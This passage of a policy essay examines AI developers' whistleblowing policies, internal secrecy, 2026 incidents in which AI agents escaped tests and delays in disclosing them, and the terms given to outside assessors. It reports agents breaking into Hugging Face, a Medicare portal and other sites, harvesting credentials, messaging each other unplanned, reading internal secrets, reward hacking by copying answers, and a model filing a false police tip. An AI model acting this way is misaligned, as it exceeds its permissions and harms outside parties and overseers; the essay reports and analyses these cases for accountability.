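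This only partly solves the problem for the researcher who thinks the tests were too gentle. Compliance has to find out whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, which OpenAI does not consider a formal investigation. If the committee already knew the tests were weak and approved the model anyway, Compliance could close the matter. This is defensible because people disagree about safety in good faith and a compliance officer shouldn't normally overrule specialists. But it means nobody independent of the original decision has to review it, and the policy offers no appeal.

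OpenAI's deadlines also apply to reports of misconduct rather than safety concerns. The company aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days and normally gives an update within 30. When its review of an anonymous safety concern ends, it tells the person who raised it, but it doesn't promise a date.

AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls the policy the most comprehensive from any frontier developer. AIWI had reviewed the older, three-page version and found that the new one at least partly met eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations. The remaining gaps included uncertainty about whether staff could legally enforce the promises and how independent Compliance was from executives. An employee deciding whether to report a concern can rely only on the written policy, though OpenAI may do more in practice.

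Other companies publish less. AIWI points out that Anthropic's public whistleblowing policy covers breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, while a separate internal policy covers other misconduct. Google and Meta describe some reporting channels in their codes of conduct but keep their full policies private. When the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked companies why they kept their policies private, xAI answered that its policy applied only to its own employees. That is true of most whistleblowing policies, and it is a weak reason for keeping one private, since job applicants and regulators might also want to read it.

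For the 2026 AI Safety Index, the institute asked companies 16 questions about whistleblowing. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta gave new answers, while Google and Z.ai reported no changes since the previous year. OpenAI said its whistleblowing staff can investigate senior managers and hire outside experts without approval. Its confidentiality clauses can limit public disclosure but not reports to regulators. It still makes non-disparagement agreements in some cases, but only when both sides promise not to criticise each other.

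The institute asked which of five kinds of concern a company's policy explicitly covered. OpenAI selected four. It left out the category for misleading statements to outsiders about AI capabilities and differences between public claims and internal practice. An employee would have this kind of concern if a system card described more thorough tests than the company had run. She might still be able to report it as a breach of the law, but she would have to work that out herself.

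The institute also scored each policy from 0 to 10 on 29 criteria, using international standards and some AI-specific items. The table shows the average score and the scores for four of the criteria.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all scores | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4.7 |
| Separate channel for reports about senior executives | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Protection for reporting deception or inadequate disclosure of risks | 10 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
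| Right to appeal | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Measuring whether the system works | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

xAI averaged 1.0, and the other four companies scored 0.5 or less.

These scores are rough. Google scores nearly as well as Anthropic, although outsiders can't read its policy, because the institute accepted its survey answers. OpenAI gets 10 for an executive channel, and it told the institute that staff can report to board members. But its published policy doesn't include the board among the suggested recipients, and AIWI lists the lack of a separate process for complaints about senior leaders as a gap. The institute gives OpenAI zero for anonymous two-way communication, although the Integrity Line offers it.

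OpenAI's survey answers also described broader protection than its policy gives. One question mentioned disclosure to journalists and civil society groups as well as regulators, and OpenAI claimed to protect external disclosure "broadly" under every condition listed. In a note, however, it referred only to government agencies. The published policy protects reports to outside authorities but treats unauthorised leaks to the media as misconduct. Only the appendix for EU staff explains when the law may protect going to the press.

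A written policy shows what a company intends, or at least what it wants staff to believe. Meta's written policies scored reasonably well, but the company obtained an arbitration order against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director who had published a critical memoir. The order bars her from promoting the book or disparaging the company, with a $50,000 fine for each breach. The book is mainly about matters other than AI safety, but an AI researcher at Meta would still have reason to consider the order before criticizing the company publicly.

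A case at OpenAI is harder to interpret. In January 2026 the company fired a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. It said it had found that she discriminated against a male colleague, and that her objections played no part in the firing. She denies the discrimination. Sayidali and colleagues note that almost nobody can prove such a dismissal was retaliation. A company with a legitimate reason would also struggle to convince its remaining staff. An investigation by someone both sides trusted would help. According to the institute's scores, none of the nine companies submits its whistleblowing system to regular outside certification.

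### Legal protection for staff

California's SB 53 turns some of these promises into legal duties. It bars a frontier developer from retaliating against a covered employee who tells the authorities that the company has broken the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. The company must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates on the investigation to anyone who uses it. According to AIWI, the company must report on the channel's use to its officers and directors every quarter. These reports could bring a concern to the board even if a manager had not passed it on, though the board would still depend on whoever writes them. OpenAI's policy mentions the act but does not commit the company to the monthly updates or the quarterly reports.

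The act's whistleblower protections cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, the events companies must report under the act. An engineer on another team who finds a problem may not qualify. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, argues that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics of the industry had wanted. AIWI is more hopeful about OpenAI's policy because it lets all staff use the anonymous channel. But opening the channel to more people doesn't extend the act's legal protection to them.

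The act also counts a risk as catastrophic only if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to $1 billion in damage. To be protected, someone worried about a model that might cause a dozen deaths would need to show a breach of the act or rely on another law. General whistleblower laws mostly protect reports of illegal conduct, and poor testing may be legal.

The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Grassley introduced in May 2025, would close much of this gap. It would protect AI staff who report a "substantial and specific" danger to national security or to the public's health or safety, even if no one has broken a law. It would also protect reports made inside the company and stop employers from forcing disputes into private arbitration. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections, extended to contractors,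 as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Congress had passed neither version by August, when Sayidali and colleagues called the defence bill the proposal's best chance of a vote.

Without protection for internal reports, an employee who follows her company's advice to report internally can end up worse off. The Supreme Court has held that the anti-retaliation rules of the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial law, don't cover someone who reports only to her employer and not to the SEC. AIWI recommends seeing an independent lawyer before raising anything serious internally. It cites research that internal reporters account for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. That figure doesn't show that internal reporting is more dangerous, since most people probably tell their employer first. To compare the risks, researchers would need to know how many people report each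 way without retaliation.

Staff also need to know their rights before they have to use them. METR (2026) wrote AI company employees a guide to SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for AI developers. The code lists annual reminders about the whistleblower policy as an example of a healthy risk culture.

### Secrecy between colleagues

Some organisations deliberately restrict information between colleagues. In November 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, announced that it would keep most new results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them. Nate Soares, then its executive director, worried that some results could speed up the development of dangerous AI. He also thought researchers would think more freely if they didn't have to judge whether each idea was safe to publish. By the end of 2020 MIRI had concluded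 that much of this work was not succeeding. Critics might have spotted the problems sooner if they had seen the research, but there is no way to know.

Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, published its internal information-hazard policy in 2022. Under the policy, the company sorted projects into secret, private and public ones, and kept a written record of who knew about each restricted project. Such a record helps to trace leaks, and could also help a safety reviewer see that nobody from her team knew about a project. By publishing the rules, Conjecture let outsiders criticise them without learning the secrets.

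At the largest companies, the motive for restricting publication is at least partly commercial. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month delay on publishing "strategic" papers about generative AI, and that researchers often had to persuade several colleagues before publishing. Former staff told the newspaper that the company was especially reluctant to release papers that helped competitors or made its Gemini models look bad. The accounts were anonymous, and the company still published many papers. Competition or security can justify delaying papers on methods, but a reluctance to publish unflattering results is harder to defend because it removes one of the few ways a researcher can show a weakness to people her manager doesn't control.

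In July 2025 the same newspaper described need-to-know rules at OpenAI, under which staff working on the model that became o1 had to check that a colleague was on the project before discussing it in shared office space. OpenAI also distinguishes raising concerns from revealing trade secrets. Its confidentiality agreements prohibit revealing trade secrets except in legally protected disclosures, and it gives national security as a reason.

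Restricting who knows about a project improves security, because people can't leak, sell or be tricked into revealing a method they have never seen, and a frontier developer has thousands of staff whom a foreign government might approach. But a project's members have the most invested in its success, and the restrictions keep out colleagues who might have told them they were wrong. A researcher on the project may also hesitate to complain if she can't ask a friend on another team whether her worry makes sense.

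Secrecy can itself create danger. The physicist Richard Feynman recalled that a visitor from Los Alamos to the wartime uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, found staff storing uranium in ways that could have started a chain reaction. The army had told them too little about the physics to see the risk. Feynman went to explain it, and the engineers redesigned the plant. Feynman was a famous storyteller and may have embellished the account, but the mechanism is plausible. The same thing could happen in an AI company if the people setting a model's permissions don't know what testers have found it can do.

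Nobody has measured the leaks that these rules prevent or the errors that they hide. The balance probably depends on what a company restricts. Limiting model weights and training methods to a small group stifles little criticism, because most staff can judge a model's safety without them. Limiting access to test results, near misses and objections from its safety staff stifles much more criticism and protects less. A company could also give a few reviewers access to every restricted project and let them go directly to the board. Those reviewers would be attractive targets for spies, so the company would have to vet them as carefully as the people who can copy the weights.

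## Case reports from 2026: who was told, and when

In 2026 several frontier developers had to tell outsiders that their AI agents, models that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, had interfered with other people's systems. Some of the agents had left their test environments. Others were allowed to use the internet but did things there that nobody had asked for.

The delay between an incident and a warning is the time a company takes to notice what happened plus the time it takes to tell someone. A company with weak monitoring may take months to notice, even if it then discloses the incident the same day. Better monitoring shortens only the time to notice, so a company that notices at once may still keep quiet for weeks. To shorten the rest of the delay, a company has to be willing to share an account that is incomplete and probably embarrassing.

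| Incident | Event | Company noticed | Affected party heard from company | Government heard | Public heard | Days to notice, then to tell the affected party |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 20 | July 20 | EU AI Office, date unclear | July 16 from Hugging Face, July 21 from OpenAI | 9, then 0 |
| OpenAI agent in Australia's Medicare portal | June 19 | By August 12 | September 10 | September 10; cyber agency September 15 | September 23 from the prime minister | Up to 54, then at least 29 |
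| Google's Gemini at three companies | May | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | September 18, after a press inquiry | Unclear |
| Anthropic's Claude at three organisations | April onwards | July 24 | July 27 (two of the three) | Unclear | July 30 | At least 85 for the earliest, then 3 |
| Claude and 20 US visa forms | May and August | Unclear | By October 9 | By October 9 | October 9 | Unclear |
| Claude and a false police tip | July 18 | Late September | Early October | By October 9 | October 9 | About 70, then fewer than 20 |

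### OpenAI and Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, with some safeguards switched off, when agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, so a system card would probably never have described it.

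Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, and on July 16 it published *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which attributed the attack to an autonomous system of AI agents. Hugging Face didn't know whose model the agents were using, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The next day OpenAI, which did not yet know that the agents were its own, contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data.

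On July 19 a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to odd activity in one of its tests. Staff saw no link to Hugging Face at first. On July 20 they found Hugging Face credentials that OpenAI's agents had collected, and Hugging Face confirmed that some of them matched credentials its attacker had taken. That day OpenAI told Hugging Face that OpenAI's agents were probably responsible for the attack, and it told the public on July 21.

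OpenAI took nine days from the start of the break-in to recognise its part in it, but only one more day to say so publicly. By then the public had known about the attack for five days, but only because the victim, Hugging Face, had good monitoring of its own. Hugging Face's evidence also helped OpenAI connect the alert to the attack sooner.

Fuller accounts came later. OpenAI staff gave a talk at the Black Hat security conference on August 5, and the company published its 37-page technical report on August 26, 36 days after its first statement. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research published their own investigation the same day. Fischer and Presta (2026) report in *AI Goes Off Script* that OpenAI also told the EU's AI Office about the attack, though it's unclear whether the law required this.

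#### What staff had seen earlier

The nine days are counted from the break-in, but people at OpenAI had seen signs of trouble well before it. Around May 26, an internal team noticed agents passing messages to each other in an unplanned way and using the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to agents in a cybersecurity test. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop.

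On July 5, after an outage, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of an internal system. OpenAI shut that system down and a day later told the software's maker about the flaw involved. It restarted its cybersecurity tests on July 7, and by July 8 agents were on the public internet again.

Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, describes warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that some of them "could have triggered an earlier response". It also says that the messages between agents, and what they meant, "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response" in early July. Yet the responders had known about the messages since June 27, and it remains unclear why the news had not reached those leaders.

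The May and June signals were probably less obvious at the time than they look in hindsight. Monitoring tools produce plenty of alerts, and an agent probing a network during a hacking test doesn't look very strange. The July 5 discovery is harder to excuse. Responders had found an administrator-level compromise, and OpenAI took it seriously enough to report it to another company within a day, but the tests were running again two days later.

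Before the break-in at Hugging Face, these events were mostly near misses. OpenAI first described the May activity publicly at Black Hat, about ten weeks after staff had noticed it. A short warning to other developers in late June might have led them to check their own tests a month sooner. When Anthropic checked in July, it found three incidents within two days.

#### What the technical report left out

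OpenAI's report disclosed more than its early statements had, including that in May, agents doing unrelated research had used other people's Hugging Face credentials. But it left things out, as Forlini (2026) found in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. The report has no code, although Hugging Face had included some in its own report on July 29. It doesn't reproduce the messages between agents that OpenAI staff had shown at Black Hat, and it omits the prompt researchers used to instruct the agents.

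Leaving out code is defensible, since code could help attackers. The prompt matters more to most readers because it would help them judge how far the agents had strayed from their instructions. Anthropic described the instructions in the prompts from its own incidents, and this gave attackers no obvious help.

OpenAI also revised its account of the incident over the summer. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* lists some later additions, including limited use of four accounts on outside services and a statement that Astra, OpenAI's next flagship model, was not involved. It argues that such corrections are not a failure of reporting if the company dates them and doesn't change its claims silently. That seems right, because a company that has to be correct the first time will wait longer to publish.

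Still, early statements can leave the wrong impression. The technical report added that on July 19 a different unreleased model from Astra's family had regained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own systems. The two statements don't contradict each other, but anyone who read only the earlier one would have thought the problem was less closely related to OpenAI's next product than it was.

### The Medicare portal

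After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI reviewed its older training and test runs and found another incident. In June it had asked an agent to research medical spending, and the agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November.

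The breach happened early on June 19, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had documented it by August 12, and emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, on September 10. The company took up to 54 days to notice the breach and at least another 29 to tell the agency. The first delay is partly understandable because the review covered billions of runs, but the second had nothing to do with monitoring. The flaw was still there when the agency's staff tested it in September, so others could have used it in the meantime.

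In the email, OpenAI described what its model had done, wrote that it had found no evidence of access to patient records or personal information, and offered a briefing. It sent the email to an inbox for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day, and they didn't see it until the afternoon of September 11. An outside researcher who had found a flaw in a government website would probably have used the same address, but OpenAI was reporting a break-in by its own model and had much better contacts.

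*OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), from the AI incident tracker Bot Mutiny, reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, met Richard Marles, then Australia's acting prime minister, earlier in September. Marles says Altman didn't mention the breach. Either Altman knew about it and missed an easy chance to tell the government, or he still didn't know weeks after his security team had written it down.

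The government was slow too. Services Australia confirmed the flaw on September 15 and told the country's main cyber agency that day, but the prime minister's office and several other responsible bodies didn't hear until nine days after the email. Services Australia didn't ask OpenAI for more details until September 22. Government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made it public at the United Nations on September 23. About 12 weeks passed after the breach before OpenAI told anyone in Australia, and the government then took about two more to make it public.

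OpenAI could have told the public about the Medicare breach when it published its Hugging Face report on August 26, two weeks after documenting the breach. Most Australians instead first learned of it from Albanese. He said the company had taken too long, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026).

On September 28 OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). It said it had wanted to finish its investigation before giving agencies a detailed account, but that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Albanese responded that the company had been constructive and open with the government since the breach became public (Xinhua, *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system*, 2026). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, repeated the apology before a parliamentary inquiry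 on October 6, saying, "We also should have handled our response better" (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry*, 2026).

Services Australia needed only the affected page and a description of the flaw to start work, and OpenAI could have sent both privately in August. There is some reason to wait for a full account, since an early warning may be wrong and a false alarm about health data could frighten millions of people. But the wait didn't produce a complete account. Reports in early October put the number of government systems the model had reached at four, and OpenAI later notified Australia about a sixth site.

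### Gemini, Claude and the same contractor

Google and Anthropic both had incidents in tests involving Irregular, a company that runs cybersecurity evaluations of AI models. They handled them very differently.

*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs, which began on Thursday, July 23, two days after OpenAI's public statement. Anthropic also stopped all its cybersecurity tests on July 23. By the next day it had found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations. In the most serious, a model got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. Anthropic contacted Irregular and the three organisations on Monday, July 27, and published its account on July 30.

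Three days, including a weekend, is a short time to tell the victims, though Anthropic had reached only two of the three by the time it published, and neither had noticed anything. Detection was much slower. The earliest incidents dated from April, so at least one went unnoticed for 85 days or more. Anthropic acknowledges that it and Irregular could have checked the internet connections beforehand and read the test records more thoroughly. Nobody had gone looking for the evidence earlier, and the quick result in July suggests that it wouldn't have been hard to find.

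In May, Google's Gemini got into the websites of three companies, which it wrongly treated as part of a test. *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported the incident on September 18, at least 110 days later, following a story in the Wall Street Journal. Google had said nothing publicly until the Journal approached it. Fischer and Presta put the delay at nearly two months, presumably counting from when Google found out. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) notes that by September, Google was one of the few leading developers that hadn't disclosed a security lapse. Meta had reported one during the summer.

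Google's reason was that it didn't consider the episode an example of misalignment. Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026) quotes Google describing the case as "mistaken identity". Heather Adkins, a vice president of security engineering at Google, said the model had stopped in all three instances and "acted appropriately".

The distinction between a misaligned AI and a confused one helps an engineer decide what to fix, but it's a poor test of whether to disclose an incident. If an AI has broken into a company's website, that company has the same work to do in either case.

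It can also take a while to tell an operational failure from an alignment failure. In July, Anthropic thought its own incidents were closer to an operational failure, but published them anyway. By September, after further study, it had identified two recurring alignment problems: the models tended to disregard evidence that they were on the real internet, and they were willing to take harmful actions to finish a task. If Anthropic had followed Google's rule in July, it would not have published incidents that it later judged to be partly alignment failures.

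Google's case may well have been milder. One Claude model kept attacking after recognising that its target was real, whereas Google says Gemini stopped. It's unclear when Google told the three companies. If it told them promptly and in private, the people who most needed the information had it. The public silence would then have mainly harmed other developers using the same contractor, who could have checked their own tests earlier.

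A tester can also disclose before the developer does. On August 4, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. Anthropic discussed the case at the end of the month in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

### Visa forms and a false police tip

On October 9 Anthropic published a further set of incidents, which it considered much less severe, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Some involved websites of federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic said it had notified each agency and briefed the White House. It didn't name the organisations, both at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

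In one case, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US visa form, but the copy didn't load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, counts 20 incomplete applications. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model sent one in May and 19 in August, and the department hadn't processed any of them when the problem became known.

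The August applications are more troubling because Anthropic had promised on July 30 to expand its monitoring of test records, yet weeks later a model was still filing government forms without anyone stopping it. The July review had covered cybersecurity tests, while these forms came from a different kind of work, which a company can easily miss if it searches only where the last incident happened.

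Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was making up and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it came across a police tip form for an unsolved murder. It submitted a tip saying it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene. Staff had told the model not to log in, create accounts or enter personal data, but hadn't ruled out submitting forms. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the tip was dated July 18, was flagged as spam and never reached investigators.

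The Philadelphia police identified themselves as the recipients and called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) puts the delay at two months. By Hoefer's dates, Anthropic took about ten weeks to detect the tip, in late September, and less than three weeks to tell the police, in early October.

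That makes Anthropic's conduct better than OpenAI's in the Medicare case, but it wouldn't have helped a detective who had spent August looking for a witness who didn't exist. The police had good reason to complain about the whole wait, since it would have affected them the same way whichever part was slow. Anthropic has turned off live internet access for its internal tests until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

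### Findings without an outside victim

Anthropic's October report also covers behaviour that did no obvious harm to anyone outside the company, such as a model getting around limits on one of its own tools. Companies sometimes publish findings like this even though outsiders were unlikely to discover them.

In its technical report on the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI disclosed that agents had also broken into OpenAI's own systems. According to Sabin, the agents read 956 secrets stored there, including credentials for the company's cybersecurity monitoring tool.

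OpenAI also acknowledged that its training may have encouraged the behaviour behind the attack. In one training run, agents increasingly learned to exploit parts of their environment when their intended tools were missing or didn't work, and the training sometimes rewarded them for it. One agent got into the program it was supposed to recreate, copied the answer and received a reward for completing the task.

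Publishing these findings gave critics reasons to doubt OpenAI's security and its training methods. It also helped other developers, who can now check whether their own training rewards the same behaviour. But OpenAI was already under pressure to explain the attack, and it might not have published the same findings if the agents had never reached Hugging Face.

A laboratory finding is easier to disclose because no victim is waiting for an apology, and the company can choose the date, finish its experiments and explain the result in its own terms. Outsiders also have no event from which to measure a delay, so a company could hold such a finding for months without anyone complaining.

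When an incident has a victim, a candid report is also more likely to become evidence in court. Alabama's attorney general had already subpoenaed OpenAI about Hugging Face when OpenAI published its technical report, as Sabin noted at the time. OpenAI still included the May and June warnings, so legal risk doesn't always stop a company from disclosing such information. But OpenAI's lawyers took part in the response and may have influenced what else went into the report.

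### Cases that never came to light

These incidents aren't a random sample, and most of them became public because of a single detection. Hugging Face noticed an intruder and published what it knew, which helped OpenAI recognise its own agents. The attack led OpenAI to examine its earlier runs, where it found the Medicare breach, and OpenAI's statement led Anthropic to start its review. If Hugging Face's monitoring had been weaker, several of these cases might still be unknown.

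The delays in the table are also probably shorter than the true ones. Suppose ten incidents happened in the spring, and six became public after three months while the other four never did. Anyone working from public reports would calculate an average delay of three months, because the four undisclosed incidents wouldn't be in the data. An incident from 2026 that a company discloses in 2028 will have a long delay, but nobody can count it yet.

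Readers also can't use the table to rank the companies, because counting rows would favor those that search least. Anthropic accounts for three of the six rows partly because it searched its records and published what it found. A developer that doesn't appear may have had no incidents, may never have looked for them, or may have decided not to disclose them.

Outsiders can learn more from what a company doesn't report if it says where it has looked. At the Australian hearing in October, Anthropic said it had reviewed its own records and found no unauthorised contact with Australian government systems. Outsiders couldn't check that claim, but a later discovery could prove it wrong. Anthropic's July report went further by giving the number of runs the company had reviewed and the kind of test they came from, so readers could also see which tests it hadn't yet searched.

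## What outside assessors, business partners and rivals are shown

An outsider has to see a company's records to check its claims about them. The company usually decides which outsiders can see the records, which dates they can look at and what they can publish. Those terms are also evidence, because a company takes a bigger risk when it lets outsiders choose their own questions than when it assigns the questions.

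### The outside inquiry into the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI brought in outsiders while it was still doing its own investigation of the July attack. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) details the terms they worked under.

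OpenAI had planned to give the investigators two days in late July. In their first report, they raised questions about how OpenAI had put the data together, so it invited them back for two more days. They pointed out gaps in their second report, and OpenAI invited them back again and gave them a fuller set of data. They eventually received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had sent each other. The three investigators couldn't read all of it, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they say were often unreliable. They mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. They couldn't run the internal research model behind most of the activity, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either.

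OpenAI also chose the dates, June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the transcripts came from July 7 or later. The investigators had seven set questions, including what the agents did and how they reasoned. The scope excluded earlier incidents during training, a later breach of OpenAI's own systems, the company's investigation and its planned fixes. Readers can therefore learn much more from the report about the agents than about OpenAI. They can't learn why the June warnings didn't reach the right leaders, or whether the fixes are likely to work.

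OpenAI could remove any non-public information except a general description of the terms. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, citing intellectual property, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others and marked where they had done so. Readers can't see what was removed, but the investigators state on the first page that, except where the text notes it, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

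The investigators didn't see OpenAI's technical report before publication and didn't try to confirm it, so their work is no reason to trust the report's account of OpenAI's response.

METR took no fee, though it used roughly $400,000 in free credits to run OpenAI's models. In a footnote, the investigators write that they knew their work might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected judgement calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. They also changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone after feedback from OpenAI, but they stand by their conclusions.

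Critics objected that this wasn't independent, because OpenAI picked the period and the questions, could cut the text, and could decline to invite anyone next time. METR responds in the same report that OpenAI was very forthcoming, shared more data on request and set a strong precedent. The critics are right about the word "independent". But there is little reason to doubt the findings about the agents, which embarrassed OpenAI and rest on records that the investigators saw unredacted. The footnote is more worrying for what the report may have played down, which nobody outside can check.

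METR had already described what a full inquiry would need. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, investigators should be able to:

- run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour
- read complete transcripts or rebuild the incident
- interview staff
- search the training data for signs of similar behaviour
- ideally, remove parts of the training data to see how the behaviour changes

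METR thought this could take weeks or months. The August investigators got most of the transcripts and could question staff, but they didn't have the main model, and training was out of scope. They could describe the misbehaviour well but couldn't trace its cause.

### From final tests to embedded assessors

Until recently, outsiders often tested a model only when it was finished and about to go on sale. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests couldn't have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Assessors also learn little about the company's monitoring from these tests.

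When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it worked under a standard confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post. For the August inquiry, OpenAI had only the right to redact non-public facts. This is an improvement because a company with approval power can block a report's conclusion, while redacting non-public facts usually leaves it intact.

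Anthropic had already let METR, an outside assessor, read an unredacted copy of a report on sabotage risks from Claude Opus 4.6. METR's March review of the report summarised what the public version left out.

This kind of comparison can catch a public statement that is accurate but unhelpful. In the public version of its August report, for example, Anthropic said that AI had less than doubled the speed of its research. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the unredacted version was less definite. In it, Anthropic gave a best guess of slightly under two and leaned towards a lower figure, but also called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

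In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised assessors ongoing, employee-like access, and Altman promised the same at OpenAI. Both companies also agreed to use outside auditors or evaluators under a White House accord. The terms that followed appear in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, and the assessors' announcements, including Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. In the table, a checkpoint is a version of a model saved partway through training.

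| Assessor | Scope | Access | Publication and delay | Redaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risk assessments, beginning with how far AI speeds up Anthropic's research | Six staff with employee-like access | METR publishes and Anthropic has no veto; terms on delay unclear | Anthropic can require narrow redactions; METR can say whether they mattered |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six staff for four months; selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | Two reports; OpenAI can request a delay | Confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
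| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | METR publishes; OpenAI can request a delay | Confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; a handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety case documents | One report, with nothing on internal-only models; OpenAI can request a delay | Non-public information; Transluce can say whether redactions mattered |
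| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging training runs by examining the inside of models | Embedded researchers; details unclear | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, some for the public; OpenAI can request a delay | Confidential information |

### What METR could publish about Anthropic

METR published its first assessment under the Anthropic terms on November 5. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people had spent more than eleven weeks at the company, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on computing power, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, though a figure near 1.3 or three times wouldn't have surprised them.

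METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses at the top that Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions freely but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Although the redactions were "narrow" and Anthropic had no veto, the public couldn't check the conclusions. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is a serious reason to withhold evidence about how to do AI research faster, but it could also be used to withhold almost anything of commercial value. METR adds that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently.

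British MPs also failed to get the redacted material. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions on November 27. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied a week later that the company couldn't give the committee the full report or the missing information. White concedes that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify, and calls it a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess. Trade secrets are hard to protect once a parliamentary committee has them, but White doesn't offer a confidential briefing instead.

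If nobody else can see the evidence, a great deal depends on METR. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those people. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would probably have to step aside. METR is also small. Amodei had compared embedded assessors to bank supervisors, but Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at will, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisor.

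METR has said that it never meant to claim to have audited anyone. Its November report doesn't read like the work of a captured assessor, since it opens with how much evidence is missing. The power to revoke access is the harder problem, because it might make METR hesitate over a much more damaging finding. METR's footnote about the Hugging Face inquiry shows that it feels this kind of pressure.

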